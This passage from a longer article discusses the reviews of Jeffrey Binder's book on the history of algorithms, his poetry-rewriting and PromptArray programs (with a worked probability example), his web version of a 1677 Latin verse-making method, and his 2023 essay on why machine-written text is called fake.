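The change of emphasis matters as much as the longer time span. Binder described the dissertation as bringing together the histories of semiotics (the study of signs), poetics and mathematics. The publisher's page for the book lists mathematics, computer science and linguistic thought, but not poetics. The book still discusses some poetry, and Orthofer enjoyed its discussion of Boole's own poems, which includes one of his sonnets. But neither the publisher's summary nor the reviews mention Wordsworth or the poetic approach to computation, so both were probably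 less important to the book than to the dissertation.

The dissertation also opens with a different problem, one that mostly concerned literary scholars interested in computers. By starting the book with GPT-3, Binder gave the same history a much larger audience.

### Reviews

The reviews were favorable. Del Nido praised Binder for joining debates about language, mathematics and culture that most disciplines treat separately. He also read the book as a history of technocratic rule. In his reading, the attempt to free reason from language runs from Bacon, who in 1623 dismissed words as "idols of the market", to the developers of Google's PageRank, who in the 1990s wanted to rank web pages without human judgment.

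*Language and the Rise of the Algorithm by Jeffrey M. Binder (review)* (Petricek, 2024) appeared in *Technology and Culture*, a leading journal in the history of technology. In an extract on the publisher's page, Petricek calls the book timely and says that it puts language models such as GPT-4 into "a much-needed context". The same page quotes a review from the *Renaissance Mathematicus*, a blog on the history of science, which describes the book as excellent and says it could become a classic in its field. Publishers choose such extracts for their praise, so the page is unlikely to include any reservations from either review.

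Reviewers differed slightly on how hard the book is to read. The *Renaissance Mathematicus* found it clear throughout. Del Nido agreed until the fifth chapter, on programming languages, where he noticed more jargon and a jump in difficulty. He recommended the book as course material only for very advanced students. Orthofer called it "quite fascinating" but gave it a B. He counted 991 endnotes, most of them references, and still found the writing concise.

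Del Nido and Orthofer both accept the main argument, and neither examines in any detail whether the four schemes belong together.

### Were these schemes algorithms?

A historian could object that Binder applies a modern idea to people who did not have it. For centuries *algorithm*, or *algorism*, mainly meant arithmetic with the numerals 0 to 9. Leibniz used the word in 1684 for the rules of his differential calculus, but added "so to speak", as if he were stretching its meaning. The objection applies more to the dissertation than to the book, because in the dissertation Binder writes of an "early-modern discourse on algorithms", though many of the writers he has in mind would have talked about characters, symbols or calculation.

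Another way to write this history is to follow the word, as Mingyi Yu did in "The algorithm concept, 1684–1958", an article in Critical Inquiry (2021) on how *algorithm* became the default term for anything to do with computing. Yu suggests that the older history can free the concept from a fixation on automation and show what else an algorithm could be, in closing sentences that McCarty (2021), in *two new from CI*, passed on to a mailing list for digital humanists. Binder would probably agree, but a history of the word could easily pass over someone like Condorcet, who matters to Binder because of the problem he worked on, whatever he called it.

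A historian who follows a problem risks choosing schemes because they resemble computers and then finding that they lead up to computers. Julia Weckend, a philosopher at Oxford, comes close to this in *Leibniz and the Mechanization of Thought* (2026), arguing that Leibniz's vision of the future was far ahead of its time and "entirely consonant with modern machine intelligence". The two do resemble each other in how they manipulate symbols, but Leibniz also needed his symbols to fit the ideas that he believed God had given everyone, which a modern algorithm doesn't require.

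Binder avoids this mistake by making the difference his subject. If Leibniz had already had the modern idea of an algorithm, Binder would have had no history to write. The four schemes he studies also don't form a chain in which each inventor built on the last. Boole apparently learned only after publishing his logic that Leibniz had anticipated parts of it. The objection therefore counts against some of Binder's wording more than against his argument, though it does mean that the connection between Leibniz and ALGOL is largely Binder's own.

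## Programs that write, and an essay on ChatGPT

Binder has written at least three programs that produce text. Two use neural networks, and the third carries out a method for composing Latin verse that an English physician published in 1677. The Latin method became the main example in his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, in which he asks why people call machine-generated text "fake".

### Rewriting a poem

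*A Hundred Visions and Revisions*, the poetry rewriter on Binder's GitHub profile, dates from 2020 and takes its title from T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock". Gwern's *‘poetry by AI’ directory* lists it with other experiments from that year, such as an attempt to make the language model GPT-2 write like John Donne. Binder's program revises a finished poem, whereas GPT-2 continues from an opening.

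That requires a different kind of model. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, but a new word in the middle of a line has to fit the words on both sides. Masked language models, such as Google's BERT of 2018, learn to do this by guessing words hidden in sentences. Binder's program probably uses one. It would hide a word of the poem, get a list of likely replacements, put one in, and then do the same with another word, keeping the first change.

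A made-up example, not output from Binder's program, starts with William Blake's line "In the forests of the night". If the program hides *forests*, the model might suggest *shadows*, which keeps the rhythm. When the program then hides *night*, the model has *shadows* as context and may be more likely to suggest *light*, which still rhymes with *bright* in the line before. The new line, "In the shadows of the light", keeps Blake's grammar and meter but changes the meaning.

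A rewritten poem may suit Binder's "alien" reading even better than a machine-made novel, because a reader can compare it with the original and see how the model changed each line.

### PromptArray

Binder first made PromptArray for language models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. It lets users put logical operators into a prompt, the text they give a model to continue or answer. Binder explains, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Jeffrey Binder on PromptArray*, that the program runs the model on several variants of the prompt but generates only one continuation.

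Suppose a user wants a description of day as opposed to night. The program makes two prompts, "A description of day:" and "A description of night:". It runs the model on both and gets two tables of probabilities for the next word. It combines the tables into one, picks a word from the result, and adds that word to the end of both prompts. It then repeats the process for each following word.

The operators differ in how they combine the tables. If the model's vocabulary had only two words, *bright* and *quiet*, their probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4 after the day prompt, and 0.2 and 0.8 after the night prompt. The formulas below are common ways to combine such probabilities, though Binder's code may use others. D is a word's probability after the day prompt, and N is its probability after the night prompt. The last two rows need rescaling so that the results add up to 1.

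| Operator | Formula | *bright* | *quiet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| day or night | (D + N) / 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| day and night | D × N | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| day as opposed to night | D × (D / N) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the last row, *bright* starts with 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.2) = 1.8 and *quiet* with 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 0.2. The two add up to 2, so dividing by 2 gives 0.90 and 0.10. The day prompt alone favored *bright* by only 0.6 to 0.4. Comparing it with the night prompt widens the gap, because the comparison favors words that are more likely after the day prompt than after the night prompt.

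Binder connects this operator with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who held that language rests on differences, so that we have to understand *cooked* to understand *raw*. Binder adds that many words have no obvious opposite. The user can choose one with "as opposed to". The opposite of a narrative, for example, might be a database, as the media theorist Lev Manovich once suggested, or a scientific analysis, a photograph or silence.

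He also names as an inspiration the computer scientist Jean Sammet, who wanted people to be able to program in English. Unlike the English words in ALGOL, the words in a PromptArray prompt keep whatever meaning the model has learned for them, and only the operators follow fixed rules. Such a prompt is an odd mixture of the two kinds of language that Binder's book is about.

The blog post compares PromptArray with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model further to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Both steer a model toward some outputs and away from others. But the training changes the model for everyone who uses it, while PromptArray leaves the model unchanged and steers a single piece of text with instructions the user can see.

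Binder later adapted the program to GPT-OSS, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025, and wrote a post about it. The models' thinking mode made some of the operators harder to use. This is probably because a reasoning model writes out its thoughts before answering, and PromptArray has to add the same thoughts to every variant of the prompt, even though reasoning about night makes little sense after a prompt about day.

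### Latin verse by numbers

John Peter, a physician, published *Artificial Versifying* in 1677, and the pamphlet went through at least four printings. In it, he promised that even "he that cannot Write or Read" could follow his method for making Latin hexameters, the six-foot lines of Virgil's *Aeneid*. Binder turned the method into a web program and reports that it works as Peter said it would.

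The user picks a six-digit number and counts by nines through tables of jumbled letters. A smaller table could be made from the words *cat*, *dog* and *hen* by listing their first letters, then their second letters, then their third: C D H A O E T G N. Starting at the second letter and counting by threes gives D, O, G. With nine words in a table, the user would count by nines from a starting point set by one digit of the number. There are six tables, one for each digit, so the user gets six words.

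The number 123456 gives "impia facta inquam portābunt crīmina sola", which Binder translates as "Godless acts, I say, will bring only accusations." The meter is correct. The *a* at the end of *facta* runs into *inquam*, as Latin verse requires, and the line divides into six feet:

im-pi-a | fact' in- | quam por- | tā-bunt | crī-mi-na | sō-la

The skill was all in making the tables. If each of the six tables holds nine words, Peter needed 54 words, and each had to fit the rhythm and grammar of its place whatever its neighbors were. If *impia* is a neuter plural adjective, for example, the other eight words in its table must be able to do the same job. Once the tables were made, the user could not make a mistake in meter. A language model can make such mistakes because it learns from spelling, not sound. Glaser, in *TrochAIc*, compares AI verse with more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century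 iambic pentameter marked up for rhythm, and argues that language models entrench a limited kind of poetry.

Binder gives Peter's total as almost 600,000 possible lines, but nine choices in each of six places make only 9⁶, or 531,441. The total may include pentameters, the shorter lines that alternate with hexameters in Latin elegy. Nine choices in each of five places would add 59,049 lines, bringing the number to 590,490. This is a guess from the arithmetic, though, and Binder mentions only hexameters.

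The pamphlet's purpose is unclear. Its subtitle, *The School-Boy's Recreation*, suggests a shortcut for homework, but the scholar Carin Ruff points out that schools at the time did not usually ask pupils to compose Latin verse. It could also be a parody of craftsmen who follow procedures they don't understand. Binder notes, however, that Peter argued similarly in works that seem sincere, such as a treatise claiming that water circulates through the earth as blood does through the body.

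The materials for Binder's workshop on historical algorithms are on his GitHub profile, jeffbinder. Most are notebooks, which let a teacher put explanations and working code on the same page.

### The argument of the 2023 essay

Binder begins his essay with Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who recites a poem that addresses his cat by its "taxonomic nomenclature". The scriptwriters assumed that a machine's poem would fail by being too literal. ChatGPT had nearly the opposite faults. It could write fluently in any style, including emotional ones, but was unreliable about facts. Since its words could pass for a person's, Binder asks what people mean when they call them fake.

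He looks for the answer in the history of the word *artificial*. In Peter's time, to make something artificial was to raise it to an art, with a method that people could control, repeat and teach. Readers admired intricate rhyme schemes, poems in the shape of objects and poems that could be read backward. Peter proudly called his own method mechanical. In his preface he compared it to written numerals, which had let uneducated craftsmen do arithmetic. He hoped the method would silence the mathematicians and artisans who looked down on poets.

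By 1711 taste had turned. Joseph Addison, writing in the *Spectator*, condemned anagrams, acrostics, puns and shaped poems as "false wit". In another issue the poet John Hughes made fun of Peter's method by proposing "a Mill to make Verses" that would make wit as cheap as labor. (The inventor John Clark later built something close to it, a machine that composed Latin hexameters, and showed it in London in 1845.)

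Binder's main point is that the critics called Peter's method *mechanical* because someone without an education could do it, as a mechanic did manual work. They were not contrasting humans with machines, since the method was meant for people to carry out. A mill lowers both the price of a job and the skill it needs, and Hughes's joke depends on the idea that poetry would sink to the level of a trade.

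Binder finds the same unease in some reactions to ChatGPT. If anyone can produce a polished essay, polish no longer shows that the writer is educated. Older writing aids, such as manuals with templates for apologies and thank-you letters, drew the same complaint. They let people express feelings they didn't have in words they might not understand, but they also helped people who lacked the schooling to write such letters on their own. Binder thinks there may be something progressive in the way AI undermines cultural prestige. It also disturbs him, because a few rich companies own the technology that everyone else merely uses.

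The phrase "artificial intelligence" fits the history of the word *artificial* less neatly. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers the phrase a marketing term from the start and traces it to a proposal by John McCarthy and others for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. They wanted to attract funding, so they can't have thought that *artificial* sounded very bad. But Binder's argument is mostly about the word *fake* and doesn't depend on this phrase.

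### From 1711 to ChatGPT

The argument about class works better for Hughes than for Addison. Addison defined false wit as matching letters, syllables or words, and true wit as matching ideas, so he was objecting to the poems, whoever wrote them. One of the poets he named was George Herbert, a clergyman from an aristocratic family who had been the official orator of Cambridge University, so Addison's reason for disliking Herbert's shaped poems can't have been that mechanics could write them.

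People today also have reasons to object to machine-generated text that are unrelated to prestige. A wrong dose in a medical answer is dangerous whoever can produce it, and Binder himself mentions misinformation. A student who hires a ghostwriter has cheated just as much as one who uses ChatGPT, even though the ghostwriter's work is expensive and hard to get.

Another objection is the absence of an author. Someone who copies an apology out of a manual may still be sorry, and so may someone who sends an apology that ChatGPT wrote. But if a program writes a love poem and nobody sends it to anyone, it expresses no one's love. A reader can mind this without caring who has access to eloquence. Binder anticipates this objection, arguing that directness is an effect of style and that writers can fake it too. He is right about style, but the reader wants to know whether there was a person behind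 the poem, which is a question of fact.

Experiments suggest that readers react to where a text came from, but they can't always tell. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a language model for seven months as if it were in a poetry workshop, without retraining it. They then gave 50 humanities students and graduates three of its poems and three by well-known poets, without saying which were which. The participants labeled the human poems "human" 54% of the time and the AI poems "human" 52% of the time, so they were more or less guessing. If educated readers can't tell the difference, fakeness is not a quality of the words. But these AI poems came from long expert coaching, and worse ones may well be easy to spot.

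Unlike that experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) tested how readers rate a poem when they believe a machine wrote it. Non-expert readers rated AI poems more favorably than poems by famous poets, but they gave a poem lower ratings when told that AI had written it.

This supports Binder's view that calling a text fake is a judgment about its origin, but it doesn't show that the judgment has to do with class. To find out, researchers could give readers the same poem labeled as the work of a poet, an AI, or an untrained person filling in a template. If Binder is right, readers should rate the poem nearly as low with the template label as with the AI label. If they mainly object to the lack of a human author, they should rate it much higher with the template label. The second result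 seems more likely on present evidence, at least for poems, though snobbery could still explain a good part of the reaction to essays and business letters.

### Since the essay

Binder was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, which answered at once from patterns in its training text. Newer models, such as those described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), can search the web, run code and reason before they answer, with more or less effort depending on the task. Errors are therefore a weaker objection than they were, though still a real one. Machine-written poetry has also gained some of the prestige that Binder expected it to erode, since a commercial publisher brought out a collection by the model described in *Creating a digital poet*.

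Ownership of the models has also changed a little. GPT-OSS is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. This matters for a program like PromptArray, which needs the full table of probabilities for each next word. Companies rarely provide that table for models they keep on their own servers. Binder's worry about concentrated capital still has force, because very few organizations could afford to build such a model.

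His latest known writing on language models is a technical post on adapting PromptArray, from August 2025 or later. He is not known to have taken a public position on AI risk or government regulation of AI. The essay's closing remarks on inequality come closest, but he proposes no law or policy in them.
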